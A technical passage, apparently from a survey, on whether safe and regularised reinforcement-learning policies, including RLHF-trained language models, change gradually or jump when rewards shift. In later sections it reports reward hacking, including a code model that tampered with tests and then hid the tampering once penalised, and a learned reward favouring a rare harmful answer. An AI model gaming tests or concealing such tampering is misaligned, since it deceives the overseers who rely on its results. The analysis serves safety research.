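In a finite constrained Markov game with discounted costs, the corresponding condition is that each player has a strictly safe reply to every combination of the other players' policies. This is stronger than requiring one joint policy that is strictly safe for everyone, because it must hold even when the others behave badly.

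A single planner can face the same circularity if its priorities depend on the state. Wray and colleagues divide the states into groups, each with its own order of objectives, and the actions that remain available in one group depend on values computed in the others. They treat each group as a player and show that the planner's policy is a Nash equilibrium, in which no group can gain by changing its actions alone. They cap the payoffs, so a group gains nothing by improving on a value that is already within its slack. To prove that the algorithm converges, they assume that the group with the largest error converges first and then stays fixed. This assumption is plausible if one group leads to the goal and the others depend on it, but it can fail if two groups depend on each other.

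## Ways to make the chosen policy respond gradually

At a tie, the best safe policy jumps no matter how the optimiser breaks the tie, so a designer who wants gradual changes has to alter the problem. The designer can add a term to the objective that makes the optimum unique, pass every proposal through a filter that replaces it with the nearest safe choice, or accept policies slightly worse than the best. All three sacrifice some reward, and none works in every case.

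### An entropy bonus

The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action there, and log m if it chooses uniformly among m actions. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of α times the entropy at every step, with α > 0. The optimal policy is then unique:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α).

The action values Q include future bonuses. They satisfy a Bellman equation in which a smooth maximum M replaces the ordinary one:

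Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) M(s′), with M(s′) = α log Σₐ′ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α).

Xu proves in Proposition 4.7 that this policy cannot jump. For rewards r and r′ with optimal policies π and π′,

d(π, π′) ≤ ‖r − r′‖ / (2α(1−γ)).

*Step 1 bounds the difference in action values.* Let D be the largest difference between the two sets of action values. Adding D to every action value raises the smooth maximum by exactly D, so the smooth maxima differ by at most D. The earlier argument for the ordinary maximum then gives the same bound, D ≤ ‖r − r′‖/(1−γ).

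*Step 2: probabilities.* Fix a state and move the action values in a straight line from the old ones to the new ones. Let v(a) be the total change in the value of action a, which lies between −D and D. Differentiating the formula for the policy shows that the probability of a changes at the rate π(a)(v(a) − v̄)/α, where v̄ is the average of v under the current policy. The total variation distance therefore grows at a rate of at most

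(1/2α) Σₐ π(a) |v(a) − v̄|.

The sum is an average distance from the mean, so it is at most the standard deviation. Numbers between −D and D have a standard deviation of at most D, so the policy moves by at most D/(2α). Substituting the bound on D completes the proof.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(2α(1−γ)) is 50, so changing every reward by at most 0.001 changes the policy by at most 0.05. For reward changes of 0.02 or more, the bound is useless because no two policies are more than 1 apart. No smaller factor works in general, because if two actions lead to separate loops with equal rewards, raising the rewards in one loop and lowering them in the other by the same tiny amount moves the policy at exactly this rate.

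Xu states the proposition for several reward models, one per type of task. The agent combines them using weights that depend on the state and add up to one. The combined reward cannot change by more than the reward that changes most, so ‖r − r′‖ becomes the largest change in any of the rewards. The proof assumes that the weights stay fixed when the rewards change.

The bonus lowers the return by at most α log m/(1−γ), because the regularised policy maximises the sum of return and bonus, and the total bonus lies between 0 and that amount. For two actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.69, or 7 per cent of the range of returns if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The product of the bound and the stability factor is log m/(2(1−γ)²), which does not depend on α, so changing α to halve one doubles the other. Xu also points out that the policy becomes more random and may give noticeable probability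 to flawed actions whose value is close to the best.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, ask how large the bonus α should be when the rewards or the environment keep changing. In their simplified model, each round adds at most C₁ξ/α + C₂α to the learner's loss, where ξ is the distance the best policy has moved since the previous round. The first term is the loss from following the change too slowly, and the second is the loss from needless randomness. This bound is smallest at α = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so quadrupling ξ doubles the best bonus. However, the first term comes from the learning rate, which they set proportional to α, so the rule does not separate the benefit of randomness from that of faster learning.

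### Staying close to a reference policy

Instead of rewarding randomness, a designer can penalise departures from a reference policy π₀. The usual penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ).

If π₀ is uniform, the KL divergence from π₀ is log m − H, so the penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus. In general, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α). Xu does not prove a continuity bound for this penalty, but both steps of the proof still work. The smooth maximum becomes α log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α), which also rises by D when every action value rises by D, and the probabilities change at the same rate as before. The bound is therefore still ‖r − r′‖/(2α(1−γ)).

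Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker because it favours the optimal policies closest to the reference. If two actions have equal values, the new policy gives them probabilities in the same ratio as the reference does.

The loss of return is now at most α times the discounted divergence of a best policy from the reference. In a single decision, this bound is 0.7α if the reference takes the best action half the time and 13.8α if it does so once in a million. A good reference therefore keeps the loss small even when there are many actions. A language model, for example, may choose each word or word fragment from 50,000 possibilities. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the loss from an entropy bonus would, by contrast, be 10.8, which is more than the range of returns.

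This guarantee requires the exact penalty. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. In practice, developers estimate the penalty from the logarithm of π/π₀ for sampled responses, and often clip this logarithm to lie between −τ and τ. Clipping makes the estimates less noisy but changes the objective, and Tang and colleagues note that more data does not remove this difference.

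Clipping the logarithm in the penalty can bring the jumps back. Suppose a model chooses among three answers with rewards 1, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. Let α = 0.1. With the exact penalty, the best policy gives each good answer a probability of almost ½, and these probabilities change only a little when the rewards do. If the logarithm is clipped at τ = 3, the penalty per unit of a good answer's probability stops rising once that probability exceeds 0.01e³, or about 0.2. The best policy then gives one good answer a probability of about 0.93 and the other about 0.07. When their rewards are equal, either answer can have the higher probability, but otherwise the one with the higher reward must have it. A tiny change in the rewards can therefore change each good answer's probability by about 0.85.

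### Every action keeps some probability

An entropy bonus conflicts with rules that forbid an action altogether, because the exponential formula gives every action a positive probability. Suppose a good and a bad action differ in value by 1, and α = 0.1. The bad action has probability

1/(1 + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.000045

at each decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the probability of taking it at least once is about 36 per cent.

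Halving α to 0.05 reduces this to about 0.002 per cent and only doubles the stability factor, from 50 to 100. But this protection depends on the value gap, so it is weakest where the reward understates the danger. If an error in the reward shrinks the gap to 0.1, the bad action has a probability of 12 per cent at every decision, even with α = 0.05.

A KL penalty avoids the problem if the reference policy never takes the bad action, because the trained policy then never takes it either. A reference policy that is a softmax over all actions, as language models usually are, does not meet this condition because it gives every action a positive probability.

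The designer can also remove forbidden actions before applying the formula. The continuity bound still holds for changes in the reward, because both steps of the proof work for any fixed set of actions in each state. But if the set of permitted actions changes, the policy can jump again. Suppose a state has two permitted actions with equal values, so each has probability ½. If a revised safety estimate forbids one, the policy moves by ½, whatever the value of α.

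A limit on expected cost is easier to combine with entropy. The regularised return is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so there is only one best safe occupancy measure, and under Slater's condition it varies continuously with the reward, the costs and the limits. In the three-action example with α = 0.1, raising B's reward from 1.99 to 2.01 changes the best safe policy by about 0.006, compared with 0.2 without the entropy bonus. The best safe policies at both reward values still have an expected cost of exactly 0.2, and they give B a positive probability, which the limit allows.

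### Projecting onto the safe set

A safety filter corrects the output of the original optimiser without changing the optimiser itself. It replaces a proposal u with P(u), the point of the safe set F closest to u in Euclidean distance. If F is closed and convex, there is exactly one such point.

**Theorem.** If F is non-empty, closed and convex, then |P(u) − P(v)| ≤ |u − v| for all proposals u and v.

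*Proof.* Since P(u) is the point of F nearest to u, moving from P(u) towards any other point of F cannot bring us closer to u. In particular, (u − P(u))·(P(v) − P(u)) ≤ 0. Exchanging u and v gives (v − P(v))·(P(u) − P(v)) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

|P(u) − P(v)|² ≤ (u − v)·(P(u) − P(v)) ≤ |u − v| |P(u) − P(v)|.

So a filter with a fixed convex safe set never enlarges the difference between two proposals. It may not reduce the difference either. If both proposals are safe, the filter changes neither, so any jump between them remains.

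The three-action example shows both this weakness and the loss of reward. Without the limit, the best policy jumps from always A to always B when B's reward passes 1. The safe policy nearest to always A takes A with probability 0.2, and the one nearest to always B takes B with probability 0.1, so the filtered policy jumps at the same point. If B's reward is 1.1, the filtered policy earns 0.11, while the best safe policy still takes A and earns 0.2. The filter ignores reward, so it cannot account for A earning more than B within the cost allowance.

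If the safe set also changes, the filter can respond more strongly. Let A and B be two closed convex safe sets within Hausdorff distance h of each other, and let p and q be their nearest points to the same proposal u. Some point of A lies within h of q, so the first inequality in the proof becomes (u − p)·(q − p) ≤ h|u − p|. Similarly, (u − q)·(p − q) ≤ h|u − q|. Adding these gives

|p − q|² ≤ h( |u − p| + |u − q| ).

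The correction can therefore change by an amount proportional to the square root of h. If the filter moves the proposal by about 1 and the safe set moves by 0.0001, the filtered choice can move by up to 0.014. When the proposal is almost safe, the bound is much smaller.

### Filters whose safe set depends on the state

In robotics, the permitted actions usually depend on where the robot is, so the parameter is the state x. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) describes a common safety filter based on a control barrier function h, which is non-negative exactly in the safe states. The filter finds the action closest to the proposed one that keeps h from falling too fast, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. For example, suppose h is a vehicle's distance from a wall in metres, and the filter limits its speed towards the wall to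 h metres per second. The vehicle may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 5 metres away, and it has to stop at the wall.

Such a filter is continuous if a strictly safe action exists. *Exponential Stability of Parametric Optimization-Based Controllers via Lur'e Contractivity* (2024) uses a result of this kind, which requires a strongly convex objective, convex constraints, a strictly feasible action at the given state, and twice continuously differentiable functions. The filter's objective, the squared distance to the proposal, is strongly convex.

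Continuity does not limit how steeply the action changes. An example due to Robinson, which Mestres and colleagues revisit, has a state (x₁, x₂) and an action with four components. The controller minimises

½(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + u₄²)

subject to

u₃ − u₂ ≥ 1, u₃ + u₂ ≥ 1, u₃ − u₁ ≥ 1, u₃ + u₁ + x₁u₄ ≥ 1 + x₂.

This is a safety filter for the proposal "do nothing". The action (0, 0, 2 + |x₂|, 0) satisfies every constraint by a margin of at least 1, so Slater's condition holds in every state.

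The first two constraints force u₃ to be at least 1. If x₂ ≤ 0, the best action is (0, 0, 1, 0). If x₂ is slightly positive, this action violates the last constraint by x₂, and the controller can make up the shortfall in two ways. Raising both u₁ and u₃ by x₂/2 adds about x₂/2 to the objective being minimized. Setting u₄ = x₂/x₁ adds x₂²/(2x₁²), which is smaller when x₂ is very small because it is quadratic in x₂. The controller therefore uses u₄ alone until the derivative of this quadratic term with respect to x₂, which is x₂/x₁², reaches ½. As x₂ rises from 0 to x₁²/2, u₄ rises from 0 to x₁/2, with slope 1/x₁.

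At x₁ = 0.01, a change of 0.00005 in x₂ changes u₄ by 0.005, a hundred times as much. At x₁ = 0.001, the factor is a thousand. No single factor bounds this ratio for all pairs of states near the origin, so the controller is not *locally Lipschitz* there. The Slater gap limits how fast the best value can change, but not how fast the best action can change.

Mestres and colleagues prove that two weaker properties hold under Slater's condition, for twice continuously differentiable problems with a strongly convex objective and convex constraints. First, the controller is *point-Lipschitz*, meaning that when the state moves a small distance from any fixed state, the action changes at most in proportion to that distance. The factor may differ from state to state, and in Robinson's example it grows without bound as x₁ approaches 0. Second, the change in action between two nearby states is at most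 proportional to some power of the distance between them. In Robinson's example the power is ½, since a distance of x₁²/2 changes the action by x₁/2. The bound for moving safe sets has the same power.

The steepness matters because the action determines the next state. Suppose x₁ increases at the constant rate ½ and x₂ increases at the rate u₄. Starting from the origin, x₂ can stay at 0, where u₄ is 0, or equal t²/8 at time t, where u₄ is t/4. Both paths solve the same equations, so the starting state and the controller do not determine the path.

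This can invalidate a safety proof. Nagumo's theorem guarantees that a system stays in a closed set if its velocity never points out of the set, but it assumes that the equations of motion have a unique solution. For example, the system ẋ = x^(1/3) with the safe set x ≤ 0 has velocity 0 at the boundary, so its velocity does not point outwards there. One solution starting at 0 stays there, but another, x(t) = (2t/3)^(3/2), leaves the safe set immediately. A filter can therefore satisfy its constraint in every safe state without guaranteeing that the system stays safe.

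Mestres and colleagues list conditions that make the controller locally Lipschitz. With a single control input and constraints linear in that input, Slater's condition is enough, provided that the objective is strictly convex and the problem's functions are twice continuously differentiable. With several inputs, these conditions are enough if the coefficients of each group of binding constraints also keep the same rank near the given state. Robinson's example fails this rank condition because the coefficients of its four constraints are linearly dependent at x₁ = 0 and independent everywhere else.

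Without Slater's condition, the filter can fail completely. One of Mestres and colleagues' examples has the same constraint as the factory, xu ≤ 0, and the action drops from 2 to 0 as x becomes positive. In another, the constraint near the state (1, 0) is

2ε − ε⁴ + 2ε³u ≤ 0,

where ε is the second coordinate of the state. At ε = 0 any action is permitted, and the controller does nothing. For a small positive ε it has to apply about −1/ε², which is −10,000 at ε = 0.01. No real motor could do this, and if the motor's range were limited, no permitted action would be left. When the constraints are linear in the action, a linear program can test Slater's condition at a given state before the controller computes the action, so designers can look for such states in advance.

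### Accepting a near-best policy

The set of best safe policies can suddenly lose members because it admits only exact optima. For ε > 0, consider instead the policies that are less than ε worse than the best:

S_ε(θ) = { π ∈ F(θ) : J(π, θ) > V(θ) − ε }.

**Theorem.** If F is lower hemicontinuous and J and V are continuous, then S_ε is lower hemicontinuous.

*Proof.* The inequality is strict and both sides are continuous, so the correspondence it defines has an open graph. S_ε is the intersection of this correspondence with F, so the earlier theorem on combining safety rules applies.

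So if a policy is near-best now, some policy close to it will still be near-best after a small change. S lacks this property at ties. An optimiser with tolerance ε can still jump between distant policies, since one run may stop at one end of S_ε and the next run at the other. A gradual response also requires a rule that chooses a policy from each set continuously, and Michael's theorem gives conditions under which such a rule exists.

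**Theorem (Michael).** A lower hemicontinuous correspondence from a metric space to ℝⁿ with non-empty, closed, convex values has a continuous selection.

The proof builds the selection by averaging. We fix a tolerance and pick one point from the set at each parameter. By lower hemicontinuity, each parameter has a neighbourhood where every set contains a point within the tolerance of the chosen one. Where these neighbourhoods overlap, we average their chosen points, using weights that vary continuously and fall to zero at the edge of each neighbourhood. Because the sets are convex, the average stays within the tolerance of the set at each parameter. We repeat this with smaller and smaller tolerances, keeping each new function close to the previous one, so that the functions converge to a continuous function. Its values belong to the sets because the sets are closed.

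The theorem applies to constrained MDPs when policies are represented by their occupancy measures. The safe set is then convex and the return is linear, so S_ε is convex. Replacing ">" with "≥" in the definition of S_ε makes it closed. This only adds limit points, since mixing a little of a best safe occupancy measure into one whose loss is exactly ε brings the loss below ε. Adding limit points preserves lower hemicontinuity. Under Slater's condition, there is therefore a continuous rule that chooses, at each parameter, a safe occupancy measure at most ε worse than the best safe one. If only the reward changes, the rule exists even without Slater's condition.

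In the three-action example, such a rule can mix the two policies that tie when B's reward is 2. As B's reward rises from 1.92 to 2.08, the share of "B with probability 0.1" rises linearly from 0 to 1, and the rest goes to "A with probability 0.2". Every mixture meets the limit exactly, and the loss is never more than 0.001. The policy moves by 0.2 over a reward change of 0.16 instead of all at once. If the tolerated loss is only 0.0001, the interval has to be ten times narrower, so the policy changes ten times as fast.

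For larger problems, one can choose the near-best safe occupancy measure closest to a fixed reference. The closed version of S_ε varies continuously and has convex values, so its nearest point to the reference also varies continuously. An entropy bonus also makes the choice continuous, and if only the reward changes and there is no limit on total cost, setting α = ε(1−γ)/log m keeps the loss within ε.

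### When the safe options are not convex

Without convexity, there may be no continuous near-best choice. In Torres's example with the objective x³ − x² on [−θ, θ], the best choice is 0 for θ < 1 and θ for θ > 1. Any continuous rule that starts near 0 and ends near 2 as θ rises to 2 has to pass through x = ⅔, where the objective is −4/27. Since V is never negative, the objective there falls at least 4/27, or about 0.15, below V. If the tolerance ε is smaller than this, no continuous rule stays within it for every θ, even though S_ε is lower hemicontinuous.

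The same problem arises in driving around an obstacle, where safety is at stake instead of reward. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) consider a vehicle approaching an obstacle in the middle of a road. Steering left and steering right are both safe, but the average of the two sends the vehicle straight into the obstacle. The policy here assigns one action to each state, and the question is whether that action can vary continuously with the state while the reward stays fixed.

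Their strongest result assumes that the vehicle's dynamics are Lipschitz, that the starting states include a closed loop around the obstacle, that the vehicle must reach a goal region by a fixed time, and that any loop inside the goal region can shrink to a point without touching the obstacle. Under these conditions, no safe Lipschitz policy reaches the goal from every starting state.

Suppose such a policy exists, and a vehicle starts from every point of the loop at the same moment. Nearby vehicles stay near each other because the policy and the dynamics are Lipschitz, so at each later time their positions still form a closed loop. This loop moves continuously without touching the obstacle and ends in the goal region, where it can shrink to a point. The original loop could therefore shrink to a point without touching the obstacle, which is impossible because the original loop surrounds the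 obstacle.

If all starting states lie on one side of the obstacle, a continuous policy may still be safe, for example by always passing on the left. Zou and colleagues show that this lowers performance, because a vehicle that starts on the right has to take a longer route. Their road scenario therefore rules out continuous policies only if some vehicles have no room to cross over, or if the designer insists on the shorter route from both sides.

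Zou and colleagues' algorithm, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), learns several candidate actions for each state and a weight for each candidate. It takes the candidate with the largest weight, so the action can jump when a different candidate's weight becomes the largest. Zou and colleagues compared MUPO with two standard algorithms, whose policies are continuous, in a simulation that involved steering around an obstacle. MUPO avoided the obstacle from starting positions one centimetre left of centre, at the centre and one centimetre right of centre, with an abrupt switch from one side to the other across these positions. The continuous policies interpolated between left and right near the centre, so they steered almost straight ahead.

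The dangerous starting positions covered less than a centimetre, so tests from random positions seldom included them. In those tests, one of the continuous algorithms earned about as much reward as MUPO and seemed equally safe. Zou and colleagues also tested a mobile robot travelling at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when starting from the side but hit it when starting from the centre. With MUPO's policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. In this task, a jump in the policy keeps the robot safe, so smoothing it away would be a mistake.

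Randomisation can restore convexity here, but only if the vehicle picks a side at random once, before it sets off, and keeps to it. The probability of passing on the left can then rise gradually from 0 to 1 as its starting point moves across the road, and every run is safe. If the vehicle picked again at every step, the left and right turns could cancel out and take it straight into the obstacle. Even with a single random choice, only the probabilities change gradually, so two vehicles that start from the same place can still pass on opposite sides.

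## From the theorem to trained systems: which changes count as small, and what has been observed

The continuity bounds assume that two rewards are close in every state and for every action, and that the policy is exactly optimal. Developers usually check a learned reward by its average error on data, and they stop training before the policy reaches an optimum. A policy that is optimal for a learned reward with a small average error can still do very badly under the true reward. But a policy trained for a limited time can change gradually in response to a change in reward that makes the optimal policy jump.

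### Average error and largest error

Let r be the true reward and r̂ a learned one, and let D(s, a) be the share of the training data that concerns the pair (s, a). The average error is

ε = Σ D(s, a) |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)|.

Suppose the MDP is finite, the safe set does not depend on the reward, and D(s, a) is at least d > 0 for every pair. The errors at all the pairs then add up to at most ε/d. Let ω and ω̂ be best safe occupancy measures for r and r̂. Since ω̂ does at least as well as ω under r̂,

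r·(ω − ω̂) ≤ (r − r̂)·(ω − ω̂) ≤ ε/d.

The last step holds because no entry of ω − ω̂ exceeds 1 in absolute value. Optimising the learned reward therefore loses at most ε/((1−γ)d) of the true return.

So a small enough average error guarantees a good policy, but the required error can be too small to achieve. With a million state-action pairs, d is at most one in a million. If γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 then requires an average error of at most 0.00000001.

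In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a 2025 paper, written with five co-authors, that studies this problem without safety limits. The paper proves a bound with the same dependence on d and shows that it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. It calls a data distribution safe, for a given ε and L, if every learned reward with average error at most ε gives a policy with regret below L. Regret is the lost return as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and the reward error is measured relative to the range of the true reward.

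A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than a share ε of the data. This is because raising the true reward at only those pairs to the highest reward available anywhere produces a reward function with an average error below ε. The bad policy is optimal under that function because it earns the highest reward at every step.

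Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Harmful answers can come in many styles, and some will be very rare in the training data, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. Suppose an answer in this style makes up one in 10,000 training examples and has a true reward of 0, while a refusal has a true reward of 0.9. If the learned reward is 1 for that harmful answer and correct for all others, its average error is 0.0001, but its optimal policy always gives the harmful answer.

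Collecting different data may not help. If more than 1/ε bad policies visit sets of pairs that do not overlap, every distribution gives at least one of these sets a share below ε, so no distribution is safe. For example, when ε = 0.001, no distribution is safe for a chatbot with 1,001 harmful styles, provided that each style amounts to a policy with regret of at least L.

These findings are consistent with the maximum theorem. The largest error in the chatbot example is 1, which is not a small change. In a finite MDP, if every pair has positive probability under D, the average error tends to zero if and only if the largest error does. The same correspondences are therefore hemicontinuous under either measure, though the constants differ by a factor of up to 1/d. If D leaves out a pair, the average error can be zero while the best policy for the learned reward is as bad as possible.

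A KL penalty does not remove the problem, because its continuity bound also depends on the largest error. Suppose a reference policy gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million, the true reward is 0 for that answer and 1 for every other answer, and the penalty weight α is 0.1. The penalised optimum gives the harmful answer half the time if its learned reward exceeds the others by

α log(999,999) ≈ 1.38.

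The learned reward is then 2.38 where it should be 0. If the data come from the reference policy, the average error is only about 0.0000024. As the answer becomes rarer, the error needed to promote it grows only logarithmically, while its weight in the average falls in proportion to its probability.

The paper proves a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the error is measured by how well the learned reward predicts which of two answers people prefer. The result assumes that the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability and that, for every prompt, some answer has a low true reward and is unlikely enough under the reference policy. Lukas expects real language models to meet these conditions because they concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

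### Whether training finds the errors

These are worst-case results, so one bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if no training procedure would produce that model. Lukas leaves open how far these failures explain errors seen in practice, and says that deep learning often does better than the worst case.

A bound by Tang and colleagues depends on the policy actually trained, so it can be much less pessimistic. For rewards between 0 and 1, the learned reward misjudges a policy's average true reward by at most

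C(π) × (root-mean-square reward error on the training data).

The coefficient C(π) measures how far the policy's answers differ from the training data. Its square is the average, over the policy's own answers, of how many times more common each answer is under the policy than in the data. If no answer is more than twice as common, C(π) is at most √2. In the example of the rare harmful answer, a policy that always gives that answer makes it 10,000 times more common, so C(π) = 100. The root-mean-square error there is 0.01 and the bound is 1, which equals the amount by which the learned reward overrates the policy. If the policy gives answers that are absent from the data, there is no bound.

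Training can move a policy towards such errors. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. A larger model, which had the correct answers, judged its responses. In one run the true reward collapsed, and at about the same time the gradient of the judged reward became much larger. Penalising large gradients prevented the collapse.

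Their explanation is that the policy had climbed a sharp peak in the judge's scores. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a judge that scores two nearly identical answers very differently must be wrong about at least one of them. The proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, which language models do not have. It also does not cover broad plateaus where the scores are wrong but the gradient is small.

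### Crossing a tie in a limited time

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a case where the tie is easy to locate. A language model writes programs, and an automatic checker gives each program a reward of 1 or 0. The checker accepts a correct program with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and an incorrect one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). Let

J = TPR − FPR.

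This J, unlike the objective J(π, θ), is a single number that describes the checker. It equals the expected reward of a correct program minus that of an incorrect one. If p is the probability that the model writes an incorrect program, the optimum is p = 0 when J is positive and p = 1 when J is negative. The tie is at J = 0, where every p between 0 and 1 is optimal.

The training method samples a group of programs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a simplified model of this process, Rad and colleagues derive

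dp/dt = −η J p²(1 − p)² / σ(p),

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the reward. The sign of J determines whether p falls to 0 or rises to 1, and its size affects how fast. This is the distinction in the paper's title: as long as J stays positive, noise in the checker slows learning but does not change where it ends.

The equation also shows what happens if training stops early. Suppose p starts at ½ and the checker makes both kinds of error equally often. Solving the equation for two values of J on either side of the tie gives:

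| Training time ηt | p at J = −0.01 | p at J = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

At any fixed training time, p is a continuous function of J. Its slope at the tie grows in proportion to training time, and p jumps there only in the infinite-time limit. Stopping early therefore smooths the response to the reward and lowers the reward obtained, much as an entropy bonus does.

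Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, for two passes through a set of Python tasks with artificial checker errors. Accuracy on held-out problems rose during training when J was positive and fell when J was negative, and the plots include 95 per cent confidence intervals across runs. This is good evidence that the direction of learning reverses at the tie, but it is not evidence that the trained policy jumps there. For short training, the equation predicts no jump.

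The equation also assumes that each incorrect program has the same chance of fooling the checker. Suppose instead that the checker's only mistake is always accepting one particular wrong program. If the model rarely writes that program, J is close to 1. But the program gets the same reward as the correct ones, and more training does not change that. J hides this problem for the same reason average error does.

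When correct solutions tie and J is positive, the model predicts that the one with the highest initial probability eventually takes over, unless two or more share that highest probability. If two correct solutions start with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.29, the first takes over, and swapping those probabilities makes the second take over. So a small change in the starting policy can make the limit jump, even with the reward held fixed. A solution that starts with zero probability never appears, however well the checker would score it.

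### Xu's perturbation experiment

Xu tested small changes on a much larger model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which accepts both text and images. Training used three groups of prompts, on safety, human values and general tasks, each with its own reward model. Model-2 used the same data as Model-1, in the same proportions, but had a slightly modified safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but its data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

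Xu reports significant and widespread differences between Model-1 and Model-2 on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training data, and a large difference between Model-1 and Model-3. He considers this strong evidence that small changes in the reward can shift the policy.

The evidence is weaker than that. In describing the experiment, he calls the change to the safety reward model slight but doesn't give its average or maximum size. A change that is slight on typical answers may be large on a few, and those few can determine the new policy. Removing prompts is also a different kind of change, because it alters how often the model trains on each kind of prompt and leaves the reward for each answer unchanged.

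The description mentions no repeated runs or error bars, so ordinary variation between runs is a serious rival explanation. Xu says that random sampling during training causes "run-to-run variance", and that his theory does not model this. Suppose repeated runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of 2 points on each benchmark. The difference between two such runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and across ten independent benchmarks there is about an 82 per cent chance that at least one differs by more than 4 points. Xu obtained comparable training curves and final performance with a second software framework, which makes a software fault less likely but does not replace repeated runs for each of the three models.

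Even if the change in reward did affect the policy, the policy need not have jumped. Xu's training used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. If we treat a whole answer as a single action, the continuity bound for a KL penalty allows the policy to move by up to 500 times the largest change in reward, so a reward change of 0.002 could alter the policy completely without any discontinuity.

This is only a rough guide, because Xu's training also divided rewards by their standard deviation within each group of eight answers. That step can magnify tiny differences. If four answers have a reward of 1 and four have 1.001, the rescaled rewards are −1 and 1, just as if the original rewards had been 0 and 1. If all eight rewards are equal, the rescaled rewards are all 0. Training can therefore react strongly to a difference in reward that barely affects the return.

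Xu also reinterprets other teams' results, which offer at most suggestive evidence. In one, a model trained to write code learned to tamper with the tests. After developers penalised reasoning that revealed the tampering, the model often continued to tamper but hid it. Xu reads this as a jump between strategies, though he acknowledges that the size of the penalty is unknown. In another, training Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers raised its accuracy on mathematics from 13.6 to 28.4 per cent, while the share of answers that met every instruction fell from 16.0 to 10.5 per cent. This comparison of the model before and after training shows the effect of an incomplete reward, but not how the policy responds to a small change in reward. A third team controlled the length of answers with a penalty of 0.0003 for each token by which an answer missed its target. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore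 lowers the reward by 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer. Xu states that his paper lacks systematic empirical tests of the theory's quantitative predictions.

### Problems that drift past a tie

Zhang and colleagues study decision problems whose rewards and transition probabilities change while the agent is learning. They describe the change as a path, indexed by τ from 0 to 1, and measure three features of it:

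- length, the total change in rewards and transition probabilities along the path;
- curvature, the total change in the speed and direction of that movement;
- a kink penalty, which adds up 1/g near each tie, where g is the action gap, with a cap to keep the sum finite.

They prove that a weighted sum of these three quantities bounds how far the optimal action values move. To test the bound, they built small MDPs with states arranged in a ring, where they could compute the optimal values exactly. One family of paths was long but had little curvature, another was about as long but had high curvature, and a third passed close to ties. The bound held on all three and exceeded the true movement by a modest factor. On the third family, the kink penalty was concentrated near the points where the optimal action switched.

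This confirms that the action gap can be used to anticipate a policy switch. But the earlier bound shows that a small change in the reward changes action values only a little, even at a tie. The kink penalty is therefore more useful for anticipating a policy switch than for bounding values.

Zhang and colleagues then used estimates of the three features to adjust training. Their method lowers the learning rate and strengthens regularisation when the problem changes quickly. Near a tie, it also slows updates to the target network, the copy of the value estimates that the algorithm learns from. They added the method to three standard algorithms and tested each on four simulated control tasks with noisy drift, which gave twelve comparisons.

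| Task, with the DQN algorithm | Final return, standard | Final return, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 105.4 | 262.7 |
| Acrobot | −88.3 | −74.2 |
| Point mass | −324.0 | −128.3 |
| Pendulum | −155.1 | −77.4 |

The adjusted version had the higher final return in all twelve comparisons, and the higher average return over training. Halfway through training, it had the lower return in two comparisons, both on the lunar lander. The two versions differ in several settings, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from slowing down near ties. The comparison also measures only return, not how much the policy changed.

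### Telling a jump from a steep response

An experiment that compares only two rewards cannot distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions under a KL penalty with weight 0.001, and the reference policy gives each action probability ½. As the first action's reward minus the second's goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the first action's probability rises from below 0.0001 to above 0.9999, which would look like a jump to someone who tested only those two values. Between −0.0001 and 0.0001, the probability rises only from 0.475 to 0.525.

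A better experiment would vary the reward along a line between two reward models r and r′,

r_x = (1 − x) r + x r′, with x from 0 to 1,

and train several models at each of many values of x. It would report the largest difference between r and r′ on a wide range of answers, including rare ones, as well as the average. Where the policy changes most, the experimenter would add more values of x. If the response is continuous, the change across an interval shrinks to zero as the interval does. Across a jump it stays above some fixed amount.

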